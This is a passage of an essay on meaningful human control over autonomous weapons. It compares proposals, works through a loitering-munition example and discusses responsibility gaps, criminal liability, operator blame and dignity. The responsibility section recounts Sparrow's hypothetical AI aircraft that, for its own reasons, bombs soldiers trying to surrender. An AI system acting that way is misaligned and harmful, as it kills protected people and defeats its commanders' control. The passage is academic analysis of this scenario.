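By 2016, Article 36 had expanded its three requirements into four "key elements". The technology must be predictable, reliable and transparent enough for its users to understand. The user needs accurate information about the intended outcome, the technology and the context. A person must judge and act in time, and have some ability to intervene later. Accountability must extend beyond the commander to the people who produce and maintain the weapon and those who supply the information. Article 36 left states to negotiate how much of each element is enough.

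Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, began with how armed forces already use weapons. In their view, a fighter pilot controls her missile even if everything she knows about the target comes from machines. From cases like this they derived three components:

1. Operators make informed, conscious decisions about using weapons.
2. They know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that what they are doing is lawful.
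3. Designers have built and tested the weapon, and the armed forces have trained its operators, so that they can control it effectively.

Under both proposals, merely pressing the fire button would not count as meaningful control, but Horowitz and Scharre don't require that anyone be able to intervene after launch. They think a crew can control a missile it can't recall, provided the crew understands what the missile will do. They also leave open whether someone must control each attack or whether it is enough for a senior commander to set the rules of engagement. If setting the rules were enough, their standard would permit much more than Article 36's.

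*Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Roff and Moyes, 2016) divides control into stages before, during and after the use of force. Beforehand, designers should make the weapon fail safely and give it a practical user interface, and the weapon should come with guidance about where it will behave predictably. During an attack, a commander weighs what she expects the weapon to do in that place against the risk of unwanted results. Afterwards, investigators and courts hold people to account. People who expect this have a reason to take care in the earlier stages.

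For the middle stage, Roff and Moyes require someone at the tactical level, where soldiers plan particular engagements, to order each attack. They don't accept a general's orders for the whole campaign as a substitute for that person's judgement. They are less strict about intervention, which they say may come from a person, a process or another system. A literal reading of this might allow a timer that makes the weapon destroy itself, although a timer can't detect that a civilian has arrived.

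The roboticist Noel Sharkey chairs the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of scholars that campaigns on autonomous weapons. In *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, Sharkey (2018) adapted a scale from research on how people supervise machines and stated which of its levels he would accept.

| Level | Who does what | Sharkey's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack | Ideal |
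| 2 | The program lists targets and a person chooses among them | Acceptable if the person really deliberates |
| 3 | The program selects a target and a person must approve it | Unacceptable |
| 4 | The program selects a target and a person has a limited time to veto it | Unacceptable |
| 5 | The program selects a target and attacks without human involvement | Unacceptable |

Sharkey rejects level 3 control, in which a program selects the target and a human must approve the attack, because experiments suggest that operators tend to accept a computer's recommendation without looking for evidence against it. He lists five conditions for meaningful control. The commander or operator must have full awareness of the target area when starting the attack, be able to notice and react to changes, take an active mental part, have time to deliberate, and be able to suspend or abort the attack quickly.

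The levels and the conditions can rank systems differently. An operator at level 3 who has ten minutes to examine one suggested target may deliberate better than an operator at level 2 who has ten seconds to choose from a list of five. The conditions seem to better identify what was wrong with the fire button, since they concern what the person knows and has time to consider, whereas the levels mainly describe who proposes the target.

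Daniele Amoroso, an international lawyer, and Guglielmo Tamburrini, a philosopher of science, think that no single level of human control suits every weapon. In their view, people must always catch a weapon's mistakes before it harms civilians, remain answerable under criminal law, and ensure that decisions about people's lives come from a moral agent. They use a slightly modified version of Sharkey's scale to work out what this requires in each case.

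Their default is level 1 or 2. States may agree on exceptions, written as if-then rules about what the weapon is for, where it operates and how it works. For example, if a weapon only defends against objects such as incoming missiles, and its surroundings are orderly enough, then a supervisor with a veto (level 4, which Sharkey rejects) may be sufficient. An ability to loiter, learn or coordinate in a swarm counts against an exception because it makes the weapon harder to predict.

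The default prevents an army from escaping the strict rule by building a weapon that nobody anticipated. Amoroso and Tamburrini consider this an advantage over the ICRC's proposals, which prohibit two classes of autonomous weapon and restrict the others but contain no such default. The disadvantage is that each exception needs international agreement, and in the CCW one government could block an exception that nearly everyone else thought sensible.

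### Limits on target, area, time and number

Before launch, a commander can decide what a weapon will be able to hit, even if she can't steer it afterward. Article 36 illustrates this with sensor-fused munitions such as the SMArt 155. The commander sets the location of a search area shortly before firing. The munition's sensors then scan that area for a signature such as the heat of a combat vehicle's engine, and the munition strikes the first object that matches. Although the commander doesn't choose the specific vehicle, she chooses where the munition searches and can know what it searches for and for how long.

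Article 36's *Target profiles* proposes attaching rules to a weapon's target profile, the description it compares with its sensor readings. The profile relies on indirect signs, such as a hot engine, which suggests an armoured vehicle but is also found in tractors, lorries and school buses. Adding a shape to the profile would exclude many of these, and a rule could forbid profiles that fit people. Even a precise profile can't show whether an object that was a lawful target yesterday is still one today.

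Limits on area and time help with this problem, because a commander's information about a small area will still be fairly accurate if the weapon acts soon. Over a longer period, her aims may also change. Article 36 concludes that a larger area or a longer duration always reduces control if the surroundings are equally complex. That condition matters because a naval officer may know more about a large stretch of sea than an infantry officer knows about a few streets.

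Limiting the number of engagements reduces the harm a mistake can do, though it doesn't make any one strike more accurate. Horowitz and Scharre note that a failing autonomous weapon could attack many wrong targets. A weapon that has to stop after one strike and wait for a new order can't. The limit also keeps a weapon from moving from one attack to the next without a human decision, as Article 36 and Roff and Moyes want.

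All these limits confine a weapon, but none makes it respond to what people learn after launch. If an ambulance drives into the search area in the third minute, a ten-minute limit doesn't protect it. Amoroso and Tamburrini therefore think such limits are insufficient unless the area is so small and the time so short that the choice of target can reliably be traced to a person.

They apply this test to missiles that need no guidance after launch. They accept a salvo fired at a particular line of tanks that the crew has identified, even if the missiles divide the tanks among themselves, but not a missile that searches for targets inside a "kill box", as the British Brimstone can. By their account, an earlier Brimstone that worked only in its autonomous mode didn't fit the rules of engagement in Afghanistan. In 2007 the Royal Air Force issued an urgent requirement for a modification that let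 people select the target with a laser.

### One munition over the sea and over a town

In a hypothetical example, a crew launches a loitering munition that has one warhead and no data link, and that dives on the first object matching its target profile. In the first case, it has up to 10 minutes to search 4 square kilometres of open sea for a type of missile boat. In the second, it has up to 6 hours to search 100 square kilometres, including a town, for a type of lorry carrying a missile launcher. The second area is 25 times as large and the time limit is 36 times as long, so there is 900 times as much opportunity, measured in square kilometre-hours, for something unexpected to happen.

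Even at sea, the crew needs to know about ships outside the 4-square-kilometre search area. A ship travelling at 15 knots covers about 4.6 kilometres in 10 minutes, so it could be outside the area at launch and enter it before the munition's time is up. If the search area is a square, any ship that could be in it during those 10 minutes starts within a region of about 108 square kilometres. A warship's radar could survey that region before launch, although it might miss small boats. On land, a car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour could cover 300 kilometres in 6 hours, so no survey at launch could account for every vehicle that might reach the town.

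Suppose also that the software mistakes one civilian vessel or vehicle in 1,000 for its target, and that its errors are independent. If two fishing boats pass under its sensors, the chance that it mistakes at least one of them is about 0.2%. If 3,000 civilian vehicles pass before it finds a real launcher, the chance is about 95%, even though the software is equally accurate in both cases.

| Proposal | 10 minutes over the sea | 6 hours over the town |
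|---|---|---|
| Article 36 | Probably enough control, if the crew has just surveyed the area | Not enough: the crew's information becomes outdated and nobody can intervene |
| Horowitz and Scharre | Enough, if the munition has passed realistic tests and the crew understands it | Probably not enough: the crew can't know whether the strike will be lawful |
| Roff and Moyes | Probably enough, if an officer at the tactical level orders this attack | Not enough: the search is too broad for one legal judgement |
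| Sharkey | Not enough: this is level 5 | Not enough, for the same reason |
| Amoroso and Tamburrini | Doubtful: this is level 5, and the munition searches for its own target | Not enough |

The proposals largely agree about the town but differ over the sea, where the munition is unlikely to hit a civilian and no person chooses which boat it strikes. Sharkey considers the lack of human choice enough to rule out this use. Horowitz and Scharre would accept it if the crew knew that anything the munition could strike was a lawful target. Amoroso and Tamburrini might accept it if the crew had already identified one missile boat in the area, since the munition would then be carrying out the crew's choice.

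Horowitz and Scharre's rejection of the town case is easier to challenge than the others because they set no limit on area or duration. A commander who was very confident in her intelligence could therefore claim to have sufficient information. Under Article 36's elements, her critics could also ask how old the information was and whether anyone could have stopped the munition.

The army could add a video link and require an operator to approve the strike. Article 36 might then accept the town case, as long as the operator had the time and the context to judge whether the lorry was a lawful target. Sharkey would still reject it, because operator approval is only level 3. So would Amoroso and Tamburrini, who reserve level 3 for targets that planners have chosen in advance or for places without civilians. To satisfy all of them, the army would have to let the operator look for the launcher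 and choose it, but then the munition would no longer be autonomous in the disputed sense.

### Whether the phrase is empty

The most common complaint about "meaningful human control" is that nobody knows what it means. In *Taming Killer Robots*, Cook supports the requirement but calls the standard useless and potentially harmful without further refinement. Crootof's *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"* (2016) illustrates the problem by imagining three states that could all sign a treaty requiring such control. One requires a person to approve each of the weapon's actions, another lets a person watch and veto them, and the third considers the original programming enough control.

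Supporters reply that "meaningful human control" was deliberately left open. Article 36 presented the phrase as a way to structure debate, and points out that "appropriate", "effective" or "necessary" control would be just as vague until states said what they wanted. In *Filling the Empty Box*, a post for the European Society of International Law, Amoroso and Tamburrini credit the phrase with a "constructive ambiguity". This ambiguity let governments discuss what people should do without first agreeing on where automation ends and autonomy begins.

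Crootof also thinks vagueness can be useful. States have long accepted a rule against weapons that cause "unnecessary suffering", although they disagree in good faith about many particular weapons. A flexible term can rule out extreme cases immediately and adapt as the technology changes. States then define it further through their practice.

This explains well how the talks got started, but it is a weaker argument for putting the bare phrase into a treaty. Crootof's comparison works only if the phrase excludes something on every plausible reading. The third state's reading excludes nothing, because every autonomous weapon has a programmer. Supporters need at least to reject that reading, and they can use the fire-button example to do so, because a programmer who wrote the software years earlier knows as little about the particular attack as the person watching the light.

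Longer lists of requirements don't remove the vagueness. Crootof expects that states that accepted Horowitz and Scharre's components would still argue about "sufficient information" and "proper training". But those arguments are easier to settle than one about "meaningful" alone, where it is hard to know what to measure. An inspector can ask how old a crew's information was when the munition struck, or how often the crew had practised with it.

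### Whether it would forbid weapons that armies already use

In 2014 Sharkey's committee said that a commander must have "full contextual and situational awareness of the target area" and a way to abort the attack quickly. Horowitz and Scharre objected that soldiers have lacked such awareness since at least the invention of the catapult, and that nobody can call back a rock after throwing it. In their view, a standard that people have rarely or never met in war can't explain what is new about autonomous weapons.

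Sharkey kept both conditions in 2018. The second, that a human be able to suspend the attack, can be read modestly. An artillery officer can't recall a shell in the air, but she can suspend the attack by ordering her guns to stop firing. On this reading the condition doesn't outlaw artillery, though it still counts against a single munition that searches for hours without a communications link. The word "full" in the first condition is harder to defend, and Horowitz and Scharre reasonably prefer Article 36's request for "adequate" information.

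Supervised missile defences are a harder case for Sharkey, whose scale makes no exception for them. Amoroso and Tamburrini answer this objection by making exceptions that allow a lower level of control where the targets are objects and the task is purely defensive.

Decades of use don't prove that armies control a weapon well enough. Many armies used anti-personnel mines for most of the twentieth century before most states agreed to ban them. Article 36 asks governments to explain how they keep control of the weapons they already have, including what else might match the target profile. The answers might show that some accepted weapons should fail the test of meaningful human control. Horowitz and Scharre's method couldn't easily produce that result, because they derive their standard from current practice and treat any definition that rules out uncontroversial weapons as impractical.

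### Whether it could weaken the existing law

Crootof worries that a strict requirement of human control could make attacks more dangerous. She imagines a commander choosing between a precision-guided munition and a bomber with a pilot on board. The munition keeps the attacker's people out of danger, and because it is accurate, it may need less explosive and kill fewer civilians. If the law gave priority to human control, the commander might feel obliged to send the bomber, because its pilot could look at the target and turn back.

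Crootof therefore wants any interpretation of meaningful human control to meet at least the requirements of distinction, proportionality and precautions. States could add the new requirement to these duties but could not use it to excuse a breach of them. Her concern applies most clearly if control is a separate legal requirement. On one of the two views that Horowitz and Scharre describe, control is only a means of complying with existing law, so a commander has no reason to pursue it where it would increase civilian deaths.

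Crootof's example is a problem mainly for the strictest definitions. A precision-guided munition aimed at a target a person has chosen would satisfy Article 36's requirements in most circumstances. A pilot can't call back a dropped bomb either, so the bomber's advantage ends at release.

The floor is easy to accept where it protects civilians, and negotiators could write it into a treaty in one sentence. But Crootof would also reject any definition that puts human control ahead of soldiers' safety. That would exclude many definitions, because most restrictions on weapons make fighting somewhat more dangerous for the army that obeys them. The duty to take precautions can already require an attacker to accept some additional risk.

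Roff and Moyes have the opposite fear, that existing law will weaken if states don't add a requirement of control, because armies can stretch the meaning of "attack" while still obeying the law's wording. The two concerns are compatible, since existing law could lose force if a treaty ranked control above the protection of civilians or if it left control out. States would address both by adding a requirement of control to the existing duties without letting it override them.

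### Replacing control with command

*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) argues that militaries should stop using control as the standard. Its model is mission command, a practice with Prussian origins that many Western armies say they follow. Under mission command, a lieutenant ordered to hold a bridge is free to decide how. The paper proposes letting a machine act within the commander's intent in a similar way.

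The term is credited to Devitt (2023), whose idea was somewhat different. Devitt proposed directives modelled on the instructions patients leave for their doctors in case they can no longer speak for themselves. People would specify in advance what an autonomous system may do in a range of situations.

Hepworth and colleagues make two main practical arguments. An enemy will try to jam communications, so a weapon that depends on constant supervision may stop working when its users most need it. Direct human control also slows decisions, and armies want autonomous systems largely for their speed. To them, it seems paradoxical to deploy such systems and then restrict their autonomy to meet a control requirement.

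Both arguments work against constant supervision, but not against every version of meaningful human control. Hepworth and colleagues say that the concept assumes "a micro-management approach", yet they acknowledge that it need not mean steering the machine by remote control. Horowitz and Scharre accept missiles that nobody can recall. Limits on target type, area and time still work when the enemy jams the link, and they don't slow the weapon in flight.

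Treating a machine as a subordinate also raises a difficulty. Drawing on earlier work, Hepworth and colleagues compare the principles of mission command with what machines can do. Machines can be competent and can calculate risks, but mutual trust doesn't apply to them, and shared understanding, the commander's intent and disciplined initiative apply only in some contexts. These last four qualities are what make it reasonable to give the lieutenant her freedom. If she finds the bridge crowded with refugees, she knows without asking that her commander doesn't want her to fire on it.

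Someone would have to translate the commander's intent into conditions that a machine can apply. Hepworth and colleagues accept that controls must limit the machine's behaviour. If those controls specify the targets, the area and the time, command requires much the same work as the proposals that command is supposed to replace. If they let the machine interpret the intent, it may attack things that no person has considered.

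Suppose the crew orders the munition over the town to stop the enemy from moving missiles through the district. Attacking a fuel lorry that supplies the launchers, or the mechanic who repairs them, arguably serves that purpose. A commander who wanted to spare the lorry and the mechanic would have to limit the munition's permitted target types before launch.

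## Who is responsible when an autonomous weapon does wrong

Suppose the munition over the town kills the mechanic because nobody limited its targets before launch. It isn't obvious who is responsible. The crew didn't choose him as a target, the programmers had never heard of the town, and the munition can't stand trial. This problem is called the responsibility gap, and Suchman and Weber's account doesn't solve it.

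The best-known argument that autonomous weapons create responsibility gaps comes from the Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007), not to be confused with Article 36's later paper of the same title. Sparrow concluded that using these weapons would be wrong even if they were accurate.

### Three candidates for blame

Sparrow imagines an AI-controlled aircraft that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. The aircraft has reasons for the attack, which is not the result of a malfunction or a confused order. Perhaps it has calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden, or it wants revenge for other robots that the enemy destroyed. A human pilot who did the same would face a war crimes charge.

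The programmers deserve blame if they were negligent. But they may have warned the army that the machine sometimes attacks the wrong targets, in which case the army accepted that risk by using it. A machine that learns from experience can also make choices that its programmers could neither predict nor control. Sparrow compares the programmers to parents, whom we don't hold responsible for what their children do after leaving home.

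Armies prefer to hold the commander responsible for what an autonomous weapon does, as they do when an artillery shell lands off target. The officer who ordered the shot is responsible because she knew that this could happen. Sparrow accepts this comparison for a weapon that is merely unpredictable, but not for one that really chooses its own targets. The commander's orders influence such a weapon but don't determine what it does, so he thinks it would be unfair to blame her for its choice.

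Holding the machine itself responsible makes sense only if we could punish it, and Sparrow assumes that punishment must make the offender suffer. An army could dock a robot's wages, lock it up or destroy it. These acts would be punishment only if the robot suffered in a way that could move us to pity, and if we would owe it something after punishing it by mistake. He doubts that any machine will ever meet this standard. If one did, it would be a moral person, and its death would matter as much as a soldier's, which would defeat the purpose of sending it to war in a soldier's place.

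These three failures make the weapon wrong to use only if we also assume that someone must be able to answer for deaths in war. Sparrow thinks that an army that kills without anyone taking responsibility treats its enemies "like vermin", and that families are entitled to know who killed their relatives and why. If nobody were responsible, courts also couldn't prosecute war crimes. He accepts that nobody is to blame for some accidents, but he objects to weapons that would typically make it impossible to hold anyone responsible.

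Sparrow's argument applies to fewer weapons than his paper's title suggests. He conceded that existing weapons were still comparable to artillery. The machine in his example has something like beliefs, desires and values, and can revise them, so it is autonomous in a sense close to the human one, unlike a munition that compares a sensor reading with a target profile. He also thought that requiring a person to approve each attack would avoid the problem for some time, although armies would be tempted to drop the requirement as fighting got faster and enemies attacked their communications. Even with that requirement, a fighter pilot who fires because software has wrongly labelled an aircraft as hostile relies on a judgement she didn't make.

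### Arming someone who isn't competent

Sparrow defends his claim about the commander by comparing robots to child soldiers. Child soldiers make enough of their own decisions that their commanders don't fully control them, but the children understand too little to be responsible for what they do. He expects military robots to be in the same position for the foreseeable future.

Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, draw the opposite conclusion from child soldiers. They agree that nobody is fully responsible for some killings, such as the murder of the British toddler James Bulger by two ten-year-olds in 1993, assuming that the boys' parents could not have foreseen it. But Joseph Kony, whose Lord's Resistance Army abducted children, is responsible for the killings those children committed, because he armed them and led them into situations where unjust killings were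 likely. It is negligent to give someone tools they aren't competent to use, even for a permissible task, just as it is negligent to give car keys to an unaccompanied learner. Simpson and Müller say the same about anyone who deploys a nearly autonomous robot.

This argument is convincing if the users knew, or should have known, that the robot was unreliable. It is less convincing if the robot had passed every reasonable test and behaved well for years before it bombed the surrendering soldiers, because launching it would not have been negligent. If a well-trained soldier with a good record murders prisoners, we can still blame the soldier even though we may excuse his commander. If we excuse the commander who launched the robot, there is nobody left to blame. A responsibility gap therefore remains for machines that people can reasonably trust but can't hold responsible.

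Schulzke argues in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* that the military chain of command can solve the problem. A hierarchy helps because it determines who must test a weapon, who may authorise it and who must watch for errors, so investigators know whose failures to look for. But it doesn't identify a wrongdoer if everyone did their job properly. An army could still make the commander answer for every strike regardless of fault. That rule would determine who has to resign, but it wouldn't mean the commander had done anything wrong, and Sparrow would say it was unfair to her.

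### Deaths for which nobody is to blame

Simpson and Müller accept that autonomous weapons might cause some deaths for which nobody is to blame, but they don't think this makes the weapons wrong. They compare a weapon to a bridge. Engineers build a bridge to a "tolerance level", meaning the reliability it ought to have, given its cost, its benefits and who bears the risk. If a bridge with a 5-ton limit collapses under a 7-ton lorry, the driver is responsible. If it collapses because the builder put too much sand in the concrete, the builder is responsible. But if it collapses after rain of a kind expected once in 300 years, and a stronger bridge would have wasted money needed elsewhere, nobody is to blame.

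For weapons, public authorities would set the standard, engineers would have to meet it, and commanders would have to respect the conditions of use. A mistaken killing would be the fault of anyone who had failed in these duties, but if no one had, it might be nobody's fault.

An obvious difference is that people who cross a bridge benefit from it, whereas civilians in an enemy country never agreed to the weapon. Simpson and Müller reply that we should compare the weapon with the army of human soldiers those civilians would otherwise face. If the weapon is less likely to kill them, they benefit too, much as villagers benefit from a dam that might burst but lowers their overall risk of drowning. Under their test, the weapon must put enemy civilians at less risk than an all-human army would, and that risk must be as low as is technologically feasible.

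Simpson and Müller think a policy can be objectionable even if it leads to fewer deaths. In an example they discuss, 20 million people each have a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying, for 40 expected deaths. One policy reduces everyone's risk to 1 in a million, for 20 expected deaths. Another reduces the risk to 1 in 19 million for 19 million people but raises it to 1 in 100,000 for the remaining million, for 11 expected deaths. They object to the second policy, though it saves more lives, because it makes a million people five times as likely to die as they were before, for the benefit of the others. They think that good enough autonomous weapons would reduce the risk for everyone, though by more for the soldiers who could stay at home.

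By this reasoning, a lower average risk isn't enough. If the weapon put hunters in more danger than soldiers would, the hunters would be like the million people in the second policy. The comparison also assumes that the same war would take place either way. If governments fight more wars because their own soldiers are safe, more civilians could die even if each war is safer for them.

When the weapon does pass the test for everyone, the argument is hard for Sparrow to answer. Few civilians would accept a greater chance of being killed so that someone could be blamed for their deaths. His best reply is probably that accountability helps protect civilians, because soldiers who expect to answer for their attacks take more care.

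### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) asked what kind of control would prevent a gap in responsibility, rather than whom to blame after a disaster. They began with a theory of moral responsibility that the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza published in 1998, which holds that people are responsible for an action if they had "guidance control" over it.

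*Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) summarises the theory's two conditions. The person must act through a mechanism, usually ordinary deliberation, that recognises and responds to reasons, especially strong ones, and the mechanism must be the person's own. A thief who wouldn't have stolen a book if she had noticed a guard meets the first condition, but someone with an irresistible compulsion to steal doesn't. The thief would fail the second condition if a scientist had secretly implanted a device that produced her decisions.

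A person can have guidance control over a result even if they couldn't have brought about a different one. Fischer and Ravizza imagine a learner who steers a car to the right while her instructor, who has a second set of controls, is ready to do so if she doesn't. She couldn't have made the car go anywhere else, but she guided it. Under this theory, someone can therefore be held responsible for a strike that they could no longer stop.

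Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turn the theory into two conditions that an autonomous system must meet to be under meaningful human control. *Tracking* requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its surroundings. *Tracing* requires that the system's actions lead back to at least one person involved in designing or using it who understood both what it could do and that others could rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

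Suppose an anti-tank munition hits a bulldozer and kills the driver. In one version, the munition's sensors can't distinguish a bulldozer from a tank. A trained officer knows this, and knows there is a building site in the search area, but launches the munition anyway. Tracking fails because the munition can't respond to the difference between a military vehicle and a civilian one, but tracing succeeds because the strike leads back to an officer who understood the danger.

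In another version, the munition distinguishes the two kinds of vehicle very reliably and doesn't attack in doubtful cases. It makes a rare mistake because the driver has welded steel plates to the cab to protect himself from shell splinters. Tracking succeeds if we judge the munition as Fischer and Ravizza judge people, since someone who generally responds to reasons can still miss one. But the manufacturer assumed the army would test the munition on altered vehicles, the army assumed the manufacturer had done so, and the crew's manual explained only how to launch it. Tracing fails because nobody understood the munition well enough to answer for using it there.

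Better sensors would help in the first version, while training and a clear division of duties would help in the second. Oddly, the person who is easiest to blame is the officer in the first version, where the munition was supposedly not under meaningful human control. She seems more blameworthy because she knew that the munition couldn't tell the vehicles apart.

### Extending the will and offloading it

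Nathan Wood (2026), a researcher at Hamburg University of Technology, rejects the tracking condition for a similar reason. He imagines that his office thermostat is set too low for a visiting colleague with a medical condition. The thermostat can't respond to this moral reason for a warmer room. If he forgets to turn it up, he does something wrong, but he still controls the thermostat. Likewise, someone who fires a gun blindly into the air controls the gun, even though they use it with criminal negligence. Wood adds that international law has never required weapons to respond to moral reasons.

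Much of this disagreement depends on what we count as the system. Very few weapons could meet the tracking condition by themselves. But if the system includes the officer who decides where and when to launch, as in one of Suchman and Weber's configurations, her decisions can make it responsive. For example, she can keep a crude munition away from building sites, which does some of what better sensors would do.

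Wood uses the same idea to defend "off-the-loop" weapons, which nobody can guide or stop after launch. He thinks limits set beforehand can keep them under meaningful human control. Besides restricting the place and time, users can choose the hardware, since a weapon that carries one grenade can't bring down a multi-storey building. They can require matching radar, sound and ground vibration readings before the weapon attacks, or give it a list of markings that identify things it must never strike. Wood thinks people need to be only in what the writer Sean Welsh calls the "policy loop", where they set the rules, and not in the "firing loop", where the weapon carries them out.

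Wood calls a weapon used in this way a "will-extending" system. If an officer wants to destroy every armoured vehicle in one grid square, and knows the weapon well enough to foresee what it will do there, each strike carries out her decision. With a "will-offloading" system, the user replaces her own judgement with the machine's. His main example is decision-support software that recommends targets to someone who then defers to it. That person formally makes the decision, but the software has already shaped how she sees it. A weapon that nobody can stop may therefore preserve more human agency than decision-support software, even though the software can't fire anything.

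Wood doesn't say that all decision-support software has this effect. He also assumes that users act in good faith and excludes weapons that continue to learn in the field. Even so, his labels seem to fit the ways people use machines better than they fit kinds of machine. An officer who accepts the manufacturer's default target profile and launches because it is the scheduled time has offloaded her judgement to the weapon, while an analyst who investigates each of the software's suggestions herself has not.

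It is also unclear whether a decision to destroy a whole category of targets covers everything in it. The officer who wants every armoured vehicle destroyed probably doesn't want to destroy one whose crew is climbing out with their hands up. If the weapon hits that vehicle, it has done what she specified but not what she would have wanted. Wood could reply that the officer accepted this risk, like a soldier who throws a grenade into a building where there might be civilians. That is a good answer to Sparrow as long as the officer could judge the risk. But it makes her responsible for risking the crew's lives, which a criminal court would treat differently from deciding to kill them.

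### What a criminal court would have to prove

We can blame people morally for carelessness, but a war crime conviction usually requires more. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven note that criminal responsibility typically depends on knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. If these were missing, a government determined to hold someone accountable can't supply them afterward.

The Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, requires both intent and knowledge for a conviction, except where a particular rule sets a different standard. People intend a result if they mean to cause it or are aware that it will happen in the ordinary course of events. It is a war crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians, or to launch one knowing that it will cause civilian harm clearly excessive in relation to the expected military advantage. Several military powers,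 including the United States, Russia, China and Israel, have not joined the statute.

An officer who uses the anti-tank munition to kill construction workers is guilty, and the weapon's autonomy is no defence. She is probably also guilty if she knows that the only vehicles in the search area are bulldozers, because she knows the munition will hit them. If she knows only that there is some risk of hitting one, she probably lacks the intent that the statute requires. In the *Galić* case in 2003, trial judges at the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia applied a broader standard, under which recklessness could be enough for the crime of attacking civilians, but neither standard covers an honest mistake.

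Under the statute's rule of command responsibility, military commanders are liable for crimes by forces under their effective control if they knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent them or have them investigated. "Should have known" is much easier to prove than intent, but the rule applies only if a subordinate has committed a crime, and a munition can't commit one because it has no intent. The rule would apply if an operator deliberately sent the munition against civilians and her superior ignored the crime. If a commander keeps launching munitions that she knows have repeatedly hit civilians, prosecutors would do better to charge her for her own decisions.

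A wrongful attack can lead to no criminal convictions even when people make every decision. In October 2015 the crew of an American gunship attacked a hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The US military blamed human errors and equipment failures. It disciplined 16 people but brought no criminal charges, on the grounds that they hadn't known they were attacking a hospital. Autonomous weapons might make such outcomes more common, because fewer people would know anything about the target.

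A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, including launching a weapon that selects its own targets, even if no individual is found guilty. If the attack violates international law, the state must make reparation, often by paying compensation. In 2022 the International Court of Justice ordered Uganda to pay the Democratic Republic of the Congo $325 million for violations during a war that began in 1998.

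Victims may still get nothing. Their government has to show that the attack broke a rule, and an attack based on a reasonable mistake may not have broken one. The court can hear a case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction, and individuals can't bring one. Crootof has therefore proposed a law of "war torts", under which states would pay for serious violations involving autonomous weapons even if nobody had committed a crime. This could compensate the mechanic's family, but it wouldn't give them what Sparrow thinks they are owed, a person who can explain why he died and take responsibility for it.

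### When the nearest operator gets the blame

Institutions may also respond to a responsibility gap by blaming the wrong person. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examines accidents in which people blamed an operator who had little control over an automated system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a "moral crumple zone", the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation. This can be deliberate or unintentional.

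One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. The operators made the accident worse by shutting off pumps that were cooling the reactor. But the control room had no direct indicator of the reactor's water level, so they inferred it wrongly from another tank, which stayed full. Managers had known about a clogged pipe for weeks and had kept the reactor running. Within two weeks of the accident, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed it primarily on human error in a front-page headline. Elish doesn't deny that the operators made mistakes, but she objects to treating those mistakes separately from the decisions that led to them.

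She also discusses the self-driving Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 with a safety driver at the wheel. Prosecutors later charged the driver but not Uber, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Investigators found that she had been looking at her phone, so some of the blame was fair. They also criticised Uber's safety culture, and the company had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving.

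These are civilian accidents, and Elish relies heavily on how newspapers reported them, so they don't show how often armies blame operators unfairly. But they do expose a weakness in the tracing condition. An army could train an operator to understand a weapon, have her sign a statement accepting responsibility, and then give her eight seconds and one blurred image to decide whether to stop an attack. The attack would be traceable to someone who understood the system and her responsibility for it, but blaming her would still be unfair. Investigators should also ask whether she had a real opportunity to change the outcome. If she didn't, they can look for whoever decided that eight seconds was enough.

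### Whether killing by machine violates dignity

Some people would object to autonomous weapons even if the weapons made no mistakes and someone always took responsibility. Christof Heyns, a South African human rights lawyer, called for moratoriums on these weapons in 2013 as the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions. He later argued that letting a machine determine who dies violates human dignity, because the machine treats a person as data to compare with a profile. It doesn't understand what a life is worth, and the victim can't appeal to its humanity. Heyns thought this would be wrong even if machines chose targets more accurately than soldiers do.

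The German philosopher Dieter Birnbacher replied that people use "dignity" so loosely that it often expresses little more than strong disapproval. He prefers a narrower meaning tied to the basic rights of individuals, which directs attention to what a weapon does to them. Living in constant fear of attack may violate a civilian's dignity, but the fear can be just as bad if the aircraft overhead has a pilot.

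Sparrow's *Robots and respect* (2016) claims, much as Heyns does, that autonomous weapons fail to express respect for the enemy. A reply with almost the same title, *Robots and Respect* (2016), argues that accepted weapons are no different in this regard. For example, firing an artillery shell at a map reference expresses no more respect for the person it kills than using an autonomous munition does.

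Heyns's defenders could say that the artillery officer has at least thought about the lives she is putting at risk, but an officer who launches an autonomous weapon can do that too. The dignity argument is more persuasive against weapons that identify people by their bodies or behaviour. These weapons kill people because sensor data about them fit a profile, and no one has considered those people individually. The argument applies less clearly to a munition that recognises a missile boat, even though such a weapon will probably kill the sailors.

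The argument from dignity therefore supports a ban on targeting people better than a ban on all autonomous weapons. If the weapons would be more accurate than soldiers, supporters of the argument would have to accept that more people will die under a ban. They would then find it difficult to answer Birnbacher's question about what the victims gain from this.

### What people in nine countries think

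Campaigners often appeal to a widespread feeling that machines shouldn't kill people. To test how widespread this feeling is, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, surveyed 1,000 people online in each of nine countries in January 2026: China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"). Three uses were lethal and three were not, and both groups ranged from software that supports decisions to systems that act by themselves.

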